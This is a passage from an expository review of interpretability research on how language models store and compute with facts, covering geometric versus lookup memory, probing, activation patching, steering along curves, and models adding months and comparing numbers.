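But a list of separate facts can pass this test. For example, each element could have an arbitrary vector. Asking for the atomic number would add (1, 0) to it, and asking for the group would add (0, 1).

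| Element | Arbitrary vector | Prompt about atomic number | Prompt about group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Aluminium | (−2, 5) | (−1, 5) | (−2, 6) |
| Tin | (0, −4) | (1, −4) | (0, −3) |

Subtracting 1 from the first number and adding 1 to the second turns every atomic-number activation into the matching group activation. Anyone could work out this rule from magnesium and aluminium and apply it to tin, even though tin's vector is unrelated to theirs. The rule works because both activations contain the element's vector. A successful map therefore shows that two activations share information about an element, whether or not the elements are arranged in any order.

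The decline in the later layers also makes sense, because the model has to output the same token for elements in the same group. Magnesium and calcium, for example, are both in group 2. As their activations become more alike, it gets harder for any map to recover their different atomic numbers, 12 and 20.

Lei and Cooper found a similar pattern when they compared the probes' weights, which were more similar across properties in the middle layers than in the later ones. Some similarity is inevitable, because probes fitted to nearly the same values, such as atomic numbers and periods, will end up with similar weights. But those values are the same at every layer, so they can't explain why the similarity rises and falls. Something in the activations must change, though these experiments don't establish that it is how the model organises chemistry.

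### Shapes that appear and fade

Other concepts also seem to be clearest partway through a model. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* compared activations with human similarity judgments at every layer. One score measured whether the pairs that people judged most different also had the most different activations. The other measured how closely a two-dimensional map of the activations could be fitted to a map of the human judgments.

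In two Llama models and Gemma 7B, agreement for colour peaked in the early-middle layers and then fell. In Qwen 3 4B, it recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again. The arc for musical pitch formed in the middle layers and disappeared later, while the layout of tastes appeared early and soon broke down. By contrast, the arrangement of emotions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited, remained fairly stable through the later layers. The study does not identify a mechanism that would explain these differences.

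These scores can fall even when the model has kept the information, because both depend on distances across the whole activation. Suppose red is 1 unit from orange and 2 units from green on a colour ring. A later layer adds an unrelated difference of 3 units between red and orange, outside the ring's two dimensions, and none between red and green. Orange is now 3.16 units from red, further than green is, so the overall distances no longer match human judgments. But the ring is intact in its own two dimensions, and a linear probe could still find it.

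Layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a property that disappears at the end of the prompt may well still be available at the element's own token. Later tokens could then retrieve it through attention.

### One structure or a succession

Lei and Cooper fitted a new probe at every layer, so their scores cannot show whether the model builds one arrangement and keeps it or builds a succession of different ones. A probe might read a group from entirely different directions at layers 40 and 60. Their main findings also come from different depths. They patched the spiral in at layer 20 of 80 and saw the chemical clusters at layer 50, while the advantage of prompts about a different property appeared around the halfway point.

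Researchers could fit a probe for a property at layer 40 and apply it unchanged at layer 60. If the probe still worked, the model would be representing the property in the same directions at both layers. If it failed, they could check whether rotating the activations restored its accuracy, which would mean that the arrangement had moved but kept its shape. If the probe still failed after rotation, that would point to a different arrangement.

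The evidence so far favours a succession of different structures across the layers, at least at the end of the prompt. Activations there first reflect wording, then the element and its chemical relatives, and finally the next token. This fits the changes that Lei and Cooper report, but gives little support to the idea of a single manifold running through the model.

A model does not need every layer to retrieve a fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg used repeated patching to look for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can retrieve one of its attributes. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, these sets often skipped layers. An attribute may therefore be easy to decode with a probe at a layer that the model does not need for retrieval.

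## Two ways to memorise the same facts

A probe can find an element's group in a trained model's activations but can't show how training put that information there. Researchers have more control when they train small networks on invented facts. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used such facts to compare two kinds of memory. A lookup memory stores the facts as separate links between items, while a geometric memory stores them in the way the items are arranged.

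### A chain of four stations

Suppose a network learns about four stations on a railway line: A, B, C and D. Its training data contain only the pairs of neighbouring stations, which are A and B, B and C, and C and D. Given one station, u, the trained network scores every station v as a possible neighbour.

In a lookup memory, each station has an arbitrary vector Φ, and a matrix W holds the facts. The score is

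Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where W is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all the neighbouring pairs. If the station vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles, this score is 1 for pairs in the training data and 0 for all others. The scores of A for B, C and D are therefore 1, 0 and 0. Nothing in them distinguishes C, two stops from A, from D, three stops away. Deleting the link between B and C would leave every other score as it was, so the facts are isolated.

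A geometric memory has no table of links. The score is simply

Φ(u) · Φ(v),

so the station vectors have to carry the facts themselves. One way to find suitable vectors is to write the facts as an adjacency matrix, with 1 for neighbours and 0 elsewhere, and keep its leading eigenvectors, as for the seasons. The matrix for four stations has two positive eigenvalues, 1.62 and 0.62. Scaling their eigenvectors by the square roots of these eigenvalues gives each station two coordinates.

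| Station | Coordinates | Lookup score with A | Geometric score with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.47, 0.47) | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | (0.77, 0.29) | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | (0.77, −0.29) | 0 | 0.22 |
| D | (0.47, −0.47) | 0 | 0.00 |

A's scores for B, C and D are now 0.50, 0.22 and 0. They fall with distance, although the training data never mentioned A and C together. C gets a positive score because A and C both have to resemble B. Including the two negative eigenvalues would bring back the scores of 1, 0 and 0.

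In the table, B's score with itself is 0.67, higher than its score with either neighbour, so a network using only these coordinates would wrongly answer that B is next to B. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, deeper networks correct this by also using eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, which put neighbouring stations on opposite sides. Plots of these networks zigzag, with stations two stops apart closer together than neighbours. The zigzags usually disappeared when the researchers added facts of the form "A is next to A". They count zigzags as geometric memory too, because the vectors still encode the facts.

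### Paths the network had never seen whole

The main experiment uses a path-star graph, in which separate paths run outwards from one central node. One version has 10,000 paths, each with five nodes beyond the centre, for a total of about 50,000 nodes. Every node has its own token, which doesn't indicate which path the node is on.

The researchers trained the network on two kinds of examples. In the first, the input was a node and the correct output was an adjacent node; these examples covered every link in both directions. In the second, the input was the last node of a path and the correct output was the path from the centre to that node. The researchers included examples of the second kind for 75% of the paths and tested the network on the rest. The training examples covered every link in the test paths, but none of those paths as a whole.

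The first node after the centre is the difficult one to predict, because from there the network only has to follow links outwards. A random guess would be right one time in 10,000. To isolate this step, the researchers trained some networks to produce only the first node. Accuracy on unseen paths was up to 100%, both for a 12-layer transformer and for Mamba, an architecture without attention. On a harder graph whose paths kept splitting in two, the transformer was less accurate but still did better than chance.

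These results are surprising because Bachmann and Nagarajan had designed the path-star graph as a task that next-token training fails to teach. In their version, each prompt listed the links of a new graph, and the trained models chose a path at random even when the graph was tiny. Networks were therefore far better at finding paths in a huge graph they had memorised than in a small one given in the prompt.

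### Why a series of lookups is hard to learn

A network with a lookup memory could solve the task by working backwards from the last node, looking up each previous node in turn. For a path with five nodes, it would need four lookups before writing anything.

When a network is trained on the first node alone, getting three of the four lookups right still leads it to a wrong node, and its error is as large as if it had got none right. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore expect the time needed to learn the right combination to grow exponentially with the length of the path. They present this as an intuition, since most formal proofs of such difficulty concern the worst case in a family of problems, not one fixed task.

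The task is much easier with a geometric memory. If all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the network only has to find the node beside the centre whose vector best matches that of the last node. This takes one comparison, however long the path. The researchers found this arrangement in the trained networks, where the first and last nodes of the same path had more similar vectors than first and last nodes taken from different paths.

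They also froze the node vectors at random values and trained the rest of the transformer, which failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. In principle, it could have succeeded by building an arrangement in a later layer or learning to combine lookups. Its failure supports the view that the arrangement makes the task learnable, although freezing the vectors might hinder training in other ways.

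Networks also failed on the large graphs when they were trained on links only from the centre outwards. Language models have a similar weakness, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot recall A when given B. On tiny graphs, a transformer trained on links in only one direction still formed an arrangement, so the reverse links may be needed to retrieve facts but not to arrange them.

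### The memorisation puzzle

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four reasons why a network might arrange related items sensibly, and argue that none of them is sufficient.

Networks trained only on links also gave similar vectors to the first and last nodes of a path, so training on paths was not needed to group the nodes. After further training on first nodes, these networks briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths, then lost it.

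The network also appears to have been large enough for a lookup table. According to *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), Nichani and colleagues showed that the number of facts a shallow transformer can store is nearly proportional to its number of parameters. By their result, a network with 384 numbers per vector has room for roughly 384², or 147,000, links, while the 50,000-node graph has about 100,000, counting both directions. On tiny graphs, the researchers confirmed that networks with frozen vectors could memorise every link.

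A comparison of two training runs does not support a third possibility, that training finds the arrangement sooner than a lookup table. On a path-star graph with four short paths, a wide network with frozen vectors stored the links as a lookup table in two training steps, while a network that could change its vectors took about 100 steps to form an arrangement. The runs are not perfectly matched, because the lookup run used a high learning rate at which no clear arrangement formed.

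Finally, the arrangement does not appear to be more compact than a lookup table, because each link in these graphs is an arbitrary fact and the data has no pattern to exploit. For a cycle of 1,000 nodes, a lookup table needs 1,000 entries of about 10 bits each to identify the next node, or about 10,000 bits in total. A ring needs two coordinates per node, each with about 500 possible values, which takes nearly 18,000 bits. This calculation is informal, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the ring might be simpler by a subtler measure.

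Ordinary text is more redundant than these graphs, since positions on a line can replace a long list of comparisons. So compactness may help explain the shapes in language models, even though it doesn't explain those in the experiment.

### Why smooth patterns survive

To study where the arrangement comes from, the researchers removed the matrix W, leaving only the node vectors and the score Φ(u) · Φ(v). Each vector had 100 numbers, more than the graph had nodes, so the network didn't have to compress anything. They trained it on links alone with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It still came to rely mainly on the leading eigenvectors, a tendency called spectral bias, and for a cycle it learned a flat ring. The theory behind the circle of months also relies on leading eigenvectors, but there the vectors are too short to hold the whole matrix.

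Each training step changes the table of node vectors, V, by

ΔV = ηCV, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, T contains the correct probabilities for each node's neighbours, and P contains the network's current predictions. If the random starting vectors are long enough and nearly at right angles to each other, the network at first predicts each node as its own neighbour, so P has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Every pattern in V then shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue in C.

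For a cycle of 15 nodes, the pattern with one wave around the ring has an eigenvalue of 2 cos 24° − 2, or −0.17. The most jagged pattern, with seven waves, has an eigenvalue of −3.96 and initially shrinks about 23 times as fast. As the predictions improve, the eigenvalues rise towards zero. The eigenvalues of the smoothest patterns reach zero first, so these patterns stop shrinking and the rest fade away. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in simulations and give a partial, informal proof.

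Spectral bias explains what the arrangement looks like, but nobody has yet explained why a deeper network should prefer an arrangement to an ordinary lookup table. The small network could not have built a lookup table because it had no matrix W to put it in, but a deeper network has room for one. The researchers suspect that transformers combine an arrangement with a lookup table, since the transformers' arrangements are visibly messier than the small network's.

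### The same facts, stored either way

Training settings can determine which kind of memory forms, even when the facts are the same. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network with 512 numbers per vector on a cycle of 15 nodes. When the random starting values had a standard deviation of 0.02, the vectors formed a geometric arrangement. When the standard deviation was 1 and the learning rate was low, the vectors stayed at right angles to each other and the network stored the links as a lookup table. Raising the learning rate, penalising large weights or randomly switching off parts of the network during training made the memory more geometric.

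Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) found even less geometry in some of the networks they trained for *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* They trained small transformers to name a successor of each node in 60-node graphs, and every network was right at least 99.9% of the time. They then used the Spearman correlation to measure whether nodes further apart in the graph also had more distant activations in the final layer. The correlation is 1 if both distances put all pairs of nodes in the same order and about 0 if the distances are unrelated.

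| Graph | Links | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One successor for each node, in a line | 0.04 |
| Cycle | One successor for each node, in a ring | 0.04 |
| 3-regular | Three for each node, with no overall order | 0.33 |
| Small-world | Four nearest nodes on a ring, with about a fifth of the links redirected at random | 0.63 |

The score for the cycle means little by itself, because the cycle's links run in only one direction. The node just behind any other is therefore 59 steps ahead of it, so even a perfect ring could score close to 0. But a straight line would have scored well on the chain, and Reddy and colleagues report that the overall pattern held when they trained on links in both directions. Their measure could also miss a zigzag arrangement, which they partly acknowledge by limiting their conclusions to the distance measures they used.

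They attribute the difference between the graphs to interchangeable nodes. Each node in a chain or cycle has the same role, pointing to one successor, so many arrangements work equally well. Shared successors may also matter. No two nodes in a chain have the same successor, so there is little pressure on the network to make neighbouring nodes similar, whereas nearby nodes in the small-world graph often share several successors.

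Text is more like the small-world graph in this respect, because "December" and "January" appear near many of the same words. The low scores for chains are therefore only weak evidence against the circle of months, but they rule out the claim that a transformer always arranges what it memorises.

### Memorised but not isolated

Lei and Cooper contrast isolated facts with structured knowledge, but memorised facts need not be isolated. The path-star networks memorised tens of thousands of arbitrary links, none of which they could have worked out from the rest, yet the links together determined the position of every node. Llama could likewise have learned each element's atomic number by rote and still have placed the elements in relation to one another.

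*For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization* reports a similar result for language models. Models trained repeatedly on a mixture of texts memorised different parts of it in separate bursts, apparently as they learned each part's patterns.

But facts stored in vectors need not be related to one another. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 imaginary subjects, each with up to 16 randomly assigned attributes. Networks that could adjust the subjects' vectors memorised everything with 128 numbers per vector, whereas networks with frozen vectors needed 512 when each subject had 16 attributes. Each learned vector was approximately a sum of codes for that subject's attribute values, and the MLP picked out the value that answered the question.

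Ravfogel and colleagues checked this by freezing a trained network, drawing a new set of random facts and writing the new answers into the subjects' vectors. The network got many of them right without retraining, so its MLP had learned how to select an answer rather than the answers themselves. This is geometric memory in their sense, but one subject's vector gives essentially no information about another subject's attributes, because the attributes are random.

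If the answers had an order, as atomic numbers do, the subjects would take on the same order. Ravfogel's networks thus show how a model could produce an orderly row of elements from separate facts. The number controls missing from Lei and Cooper's work would test this possibility.

Even a memory that relates its items may miss an inference that seems to follow. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) studied simple linear networks that give each item a position and each relation a fixed displacement. The networks learned facts about an imaginary world where step x followed by step y always led to the same place as the single step z. If the training facts about z involved different items from those about x and y, the networks could learn every fact without learning this rule.

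Rydel then added one fact that connected the two ends of a known path by z. After further training, networks with one layer answered 77% of the unseen questions about z, and deeper ones answered all of them. Without the extra fact, they answered between 3% and 11%. Memorised facts can support a new inference only if they determine the relevant positions.

### Signs of both memories in language models

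Noroozizadeh and colleagues used small to medium-sized networks, a few artificial graphs and one token per item. They stress that their findings may not carry over to natural language, where names often span several tokens and text states relations in many ways. In earlier work, language models had mixed results when combining two facts without writing out the steps, as in "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" It is also unclear how to tell the two kinds of memory apart in a network with many layers.

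One way to look for them from outside is to ask the model to compare items. Most people know that a windmill is larger than a toaster, although few have compared them. If a model stores an approximate position for each item, pairs that are further apart should be easier to order. If it has to follow a series of links from one item to the other, distant pairs should be harder, because each link adds a chance of error. The table compares the two methods. It assumes that each stored position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one place, that each link succeeds 90% of the time, and that one failed link makes the answer wrong.

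| Places apart | Comparing positions | Following links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 66% |

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found both patterns in the same language models. They asked about pairs of items from familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and from invented ones, where the prompt stated who was taller than whom. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items in familiar orderings and fell with distance in invented ones. When the models could reason in writing, nearly all needed more text for distant pairs in the invented orderings. Forty people who learned one ordering by practice and read others during the test showed the same reversal in accuracy.

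This makes it unlikely that the models answer questions about population by following links from one country to the next. But they could still store an approximate population for each country as a separate entry, since that would also make countries far apart in population easier to order.

There is some evidence for lookup inside language models. *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* found that the vectors entering the second matrix of an MLP are relatively close to right angles to each other, so they interfere little, as a lookup table requires. Theorists still find this model useful. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), for example, assumes vectors at right angles for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". A network could have both kinds of memory, with an orderly arrangement in its residual stream and well-separated vectors inside its MLPs.

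Ravfogel and colleagues looked for their kind of memory in pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted linear maps from a subject's activation to the output vector for an answer, such as a person's place of birth, and tested the maps on other subjects. On Wikipedia facts that three of the models knew, the maps ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time at the best layer, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. The subject's activation therefore often contains the answer, but a lookup in an earlier layer could have put it there.

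### Errors as evidence

A shared arrangement has drawbacks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe lookup as precise and geometric retrieval as approximate. In the chain of stations, A and C have a score of 0.22 although they are not neighbours, and a network that treated this score as a weak memory would wrongly link them. The researchers suggest that geometric memory could produce false associations in this way and may also make individual facts harder to edit or remove.

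Such mistakes could reveal which memory a model uses. Ravfogel and colleagues gave some of their networks vectors too short to hold all the facts and sorted the resulting errors. In 78% to 84% of them, the network gave another attribute of the right subject, much like giving a person's occupation when asked for their birthplace. Others involved a subject with a similar vector. Among networks with about the same accuracy, wrong-attribute errors made up 84% of errors with learned vectors but only 39% with frozen ones.

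The same analysis might work for the mistakes Llama models make about heavier elements. If a model tends to give an element's period when asked for its group, that would suggest it stores several properties together in the element's vector.

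## Whether models compute with the shapes

An arrangement of facts can affect a model's answers only if later layers use it, and Williams holds that it must also be used in this way to represent anything. A probe can't establish that later layers use it. Suppose two entries of an activation each equal a number's size plus their own noise, and the next layer uses only the first. A probe fitted to recover the size would average the two entries to cancel some of the noise, putting half its weight on an entry that has no effect on the output. Such unused entries are likely because most of what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there whether or not a later layer uses it.

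### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention is a selective form of patching that replaces one component of an activation with that component's value from a second run. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues used it in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months. Suppose the model is processing "two months after April" and the second run is "six months after October". If the component carries only the starting month, the swap turns the question into "two months after October", and the model should answer December. An answer of June would mean the swap had no effect, and an answer of April would mean it carried over the second run's answer.

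The formula for the new activation is

h = h₁ + R Rᵀ(h₂ − h₁),

where h₁ is the original activation, h₂ is the one from the second run, and the columns of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. If h₁ is (3, 1), h₂ is (7, 5) and the only direction is (1, 0), the result is (7, 1).

Nobody knows the right directions in advance, so Feucht and colleagues searched for them. They used distributed alignment search, which keeps the model fixed and adjusts R until the swaps produce the predicted answers. As with a probe, researchers have to test the result on fresh examples. If the swaps work there too, the component is enough to change the answer. The model might still answer correctly without it, because other layers could supply the same information. To learn whether the model needs a component, researchers remove it and see whether accuracy falls.

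### Counting characters on a curve

The best example of a model computing with a curve is predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict a break whenever the next word won't fit. To do this, it must compare the number of characters in the current line with the width of earlier lines, although its input is a series of tokens that aren't labeled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this.

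At an early layer, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who looked only at the probe might have concluded that the model represents counts along a straight line.

A circle suits this comparison better than a straight line. An attention head compares two positions by transforming their activations and taking the inner product. If the count and the width were each encoded as a single number, the head would in effect multiply them, and the product would be largest in long lines, however much room was left. If the values lie on a circle, the head can rotate one set relative to the other so that the inner product peaks at a chosen difference. The table assumes 2 degrees per character and a rotation of 10 degrees, so the inner product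 peaks when five characters are left.

| Characters so far | Line width | Characters left | Product on a line | Inner product on a rotated circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 1,500 | 0.87 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 6,000 | 0.34 |

Some of Claude's attention heads work similarly. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and each count best matches the width equal to it. After one of these heads transforms the vectors, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head alone gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left on the line, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

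Interventions support this account. The researchers took a prompt that stopped 42 characters into a line and replaced the count in the model's activations with the average for other counts. Changing only six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting those dimensions made prediction much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers could also disrupt the count by changing the text. In files that list changes to computer code, the characters @@ mark a place where counting might start afresh. Inserting them into ordinary text made the heads attend less to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the new one correctly.

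This is strong evidence, because the researchers both found the rotation in the weights of particular heads and changed the output. But the model works out a character count anew for each line rather than retrieving it as a stored fact, like an atomic number. A model could use a curve to count characters and still store facts about chemistry as a list.

### Steering along a curve of answers

Weekdays and months are closer to stored knowledge. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight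 line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday and then Wednesday before Thursday. In a straight line, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours.

To compare the routes, they measured how far the steered outputs strayed from the model's normal ones, using

−ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ),

where p is the steered output and q the nearest normal output. The measure is 0 when the two agree. If q gives Tuesday all the probability and p splits it evenly between Tuesday and Friday, the measure is 0.35. They also ran the test in reverse. They specified a gradual change in the output, searched for activations that would produce it, and calculated how closely the resulting path followed the original curve.

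| Concept | Departure from normal outputs, curve | Departure, straight line | Reverse test: R² with curve | Straight line's R² with curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved route does better than the straight one throughout, but the first comparison favours it in two ways. The curve passes exactly through the average activation for every answer, so a route from Monday to Thursday goes through Tuesday's and Wednesday's own activations. The model would name those days in turn even if the seven activations were arbitrary and someone had merely joined them in calendar order. Wurgaft and colleagues took the order from the activations for weekdays and months, but supplied it themselves for letters and ages. The curved route also changed only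 64 dimensions of the prompt's activation, whereas the straight route overwrote all of it.

The reverse test is better evidence because the search started from a straight line and still ended up nearer the curve. But an output that favours Wednesday may simply require an activation close to Wednesday's.

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid. The model saw only a list of the words along a long walk between neighbouring squares. Its activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid, and steering them across the sheet moved the predicted word horizontally on the grid, with little vertical change. The model can't have learned this arrangement from word statistics in its training text, because the grid existed only in the prompt.

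In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a quantity that a model has to estimate. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one came close to the true distribution. The researchers call this inferred distribution a belief. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

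They then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. On the straight route, the mean reached 500 as intended, but the distribution became far too wide. Its width stayed much closer to 100 on the curved route. A correct mean alone is a weak test, because an even mixture of the two end distributions also has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of 224.

Both teams steered the model close to its output. Sarfati and colleagues did so at the last layer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the concept, and they leave steering of intermediate steps to future work. These results are good evidence that the answer depends on where the final activation lies, but they provide much less evidence about how the model arrived there.

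### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues studied an earlier stage of how the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers this kind of question. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 and converts the total back to a month, instead of turning its circle of months halfway around.

The model's mistakes suggest that it does not add months by rotating around a circle. With rotation, "two months after December" would be no harder than "two months after March". But when Feucht and colleagues asked about intervals of up to 24 months, the model was always right if the answer fell in the same year and right only 55% of the time if it fell in a later one.

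Using interchange interventions, the researchers located the calculation at the last token of the prompt, in the MLP of layer 18. Just before that MLP, they could swap the starting month with 93% accuracy and the interval with 98%. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. Using probes, they found a circle at the token for the starting month throughout the model. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

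They then moved activations between questions about months and plain sums. When they patched activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Over many such patches, it named the predicted month about as often as it answered ordinary month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the patches worked at least 40% of the time.

In the other direction, they patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. Over 60% of these patches produced the predicted number or that number plus 100, such as 114. The researchers suggest the extra 100 appears because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. The patches never made the model name a month.

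Patching from months into sums also distinguishes the two explanations. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, a single point on the month circle, but after the patch the model printed 3 for one and 15 for the other. The sum was often correct even when the model had got the month wrong. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month. For questions such as "twenty months after October", the patched model printed the right total, in this case 30, 63% of the time.

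The model encodes the sum itself on circles, but these repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, the number 14 sits at 144 degrees and the number 2 at 72 degrees. A month circle, which repeats every 12, would put both at 60 degrees. Feucht and colleagues fitted directions for the model's circles on plain sums, then used them to steer its answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked on average, but they had to make the change ten times as strong as the natural signal, and it largely failed on some prompts. Other parts of the activation evidently affect the answer too.

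They traced most of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Some respond to particular last digits, and two distinguish odd sums from even ones. The 28 include all the neurons they identified for months and weekdays, and all but one of those for hours. The table shows accuracy for intervals of up to one full cycle, with different neurons in the layer switched off.

| Task | All neurons on | Only the 28 on | Only the 28 off | Chance |
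|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The model clearly relies on these neurons, but it stays well above chance without them, so it must have other ways to reach an answer. The weekday results are less consistent than the rest. The patches fit best if Monday counts as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0, and the researchers do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not study how it converts 14 to February, or whether other models add months the same way.

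### A shared procedure as symbol use

The August result counts against the idea that Llama calculates with its circle of months. At layer 18, the activation represents 3 and 15 differently, whereas a circle of months would put them at the same point.

A model's knowledge may be just as symbolic if it adds months with the same operation it uses for other numbers, rather than with a circle specific to months. A programmer who had to add months would probably number them, add the numbers as usual, and convert the result back. That is a standard example of symbol manipulation, because the addition doesn't depend on whether 8 stands for August, eight o'clock or itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn required operations that respond to form, and a shared adder comes closer to this than a circle that works only for months. Lei and Cooper present manifolds as the form that symbolic knowledge takes, but in this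 case the evidence favours the view that the model uses the symbol-like procedure rather than the manifold specific to months.

It is less certain how far the comparison with symbols extends. The starting month and the interval behave like separate inputs, since Feucht and colleagues could swap either one alone. In plain addition, though, swapping one of the two numbers worked only about 60% of the time. Addition also gives the same total in either order, so it can't show whether the model tracks which number plays which role. "Four months before July" would be a better test, but they did not try it.

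The procedure is also less general than one a programmer would write. The model did worse on direct remainder questions, such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", than on the equivalent questions about months. Accuracy on months also depended on wording, falling from 81% to 19% when the question asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. Some of that drop may come from trouble understanding the question rather than from trouble adding, but either way the model often failed to apply a procedure it had.

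Shared addition is also compatible with isolated facts. A model could store "August is month 8" and "14 means February" as unrelated entries and still add correctly between the two conversions. The entry for August would carry no information about September, and the circle of months could be a by-product of word statistics. Alternatively, the model could use the circle to look up the month's number. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, because they track the calculation only from the last token, where the model is already using the number code.

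### Comparing numbers along one direction

A model that represents a quantity as a curve may need only part of that curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, completes prompts such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is". The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. A plot of its activations for these numbers shows a curve.

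The researchers found a single direction in the 3,584-dimensional space at layer 13 that largely controls the comparison. In one example, they took the first number's position along this direction from a prompt with 99 and inserted it into the prompt with 12 and 61. The model then answered 12, which means the patch made the first number count as the larger one without replacing it with 99. On pairs they had not used to find the direction, 94% of the patches had the predicted effect on the first digit of the answer.

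They had to search for this direction because the leading principal component was a poor guide to it. When they fitted a direction to 16 examples, it worked on all 16 but on only 69% of new ones, so they used 128.

After layer 13, an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second. The activation there is approximately

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are directions nearly at right angles, and each f rises with its number. The two numbers thus become coordinates on a flat plane, and a straight boundary separates the cases in which the first is larger from those in which the second is. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results. Freezing just 12 of these neurons greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane. A single direction in layer 15 then records which number won.

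With three numbers, the model again used one direction for each. At the second and third numbers, it recorded whether that number was the largest so far.

Hindupur and colleagues say that most of their tests show these directions are enough to change the answer, but don't show that the model needs them. The curve may also matter for other questions about the same numbers.

A list of separate comparisons explains this result poorly, because one position per number works for all 8,010 pairs. Moving a number along the direction also changes the answer as its order predicts. Qwen therefore passes the test for using the order of numbers in computation, but the extra dimensions of the curve add little to this task.

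### Order and identity in the same vectors

Those extra dimensions could have a different function. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small model in which they could separate the functions exactly. The model takes up to 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, outputs the largest so far. It has a single attention layer and represents each number with one 128-entry vector, which it uses both to compare numbers and to recover which one was largest. It is right more than 99.9% of the time.

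A straight ray would be ideal for the comparison. If number i has the vector aᵢp, where p is a fixed direction and aᵢ grows with i, the attention score between numbers q and i is proportional to a_q aᵢ, so the largest number always gets the highest score. But the model also has to name the winner, and for each candidate j its output score is

aᵢ (p · Uⱼ),

where Uⱼ is the output vector for j. Since aᵢ multiplies every candidate's score equally, the same candidate comes first for every input. The model would give the same answer whatever it read.

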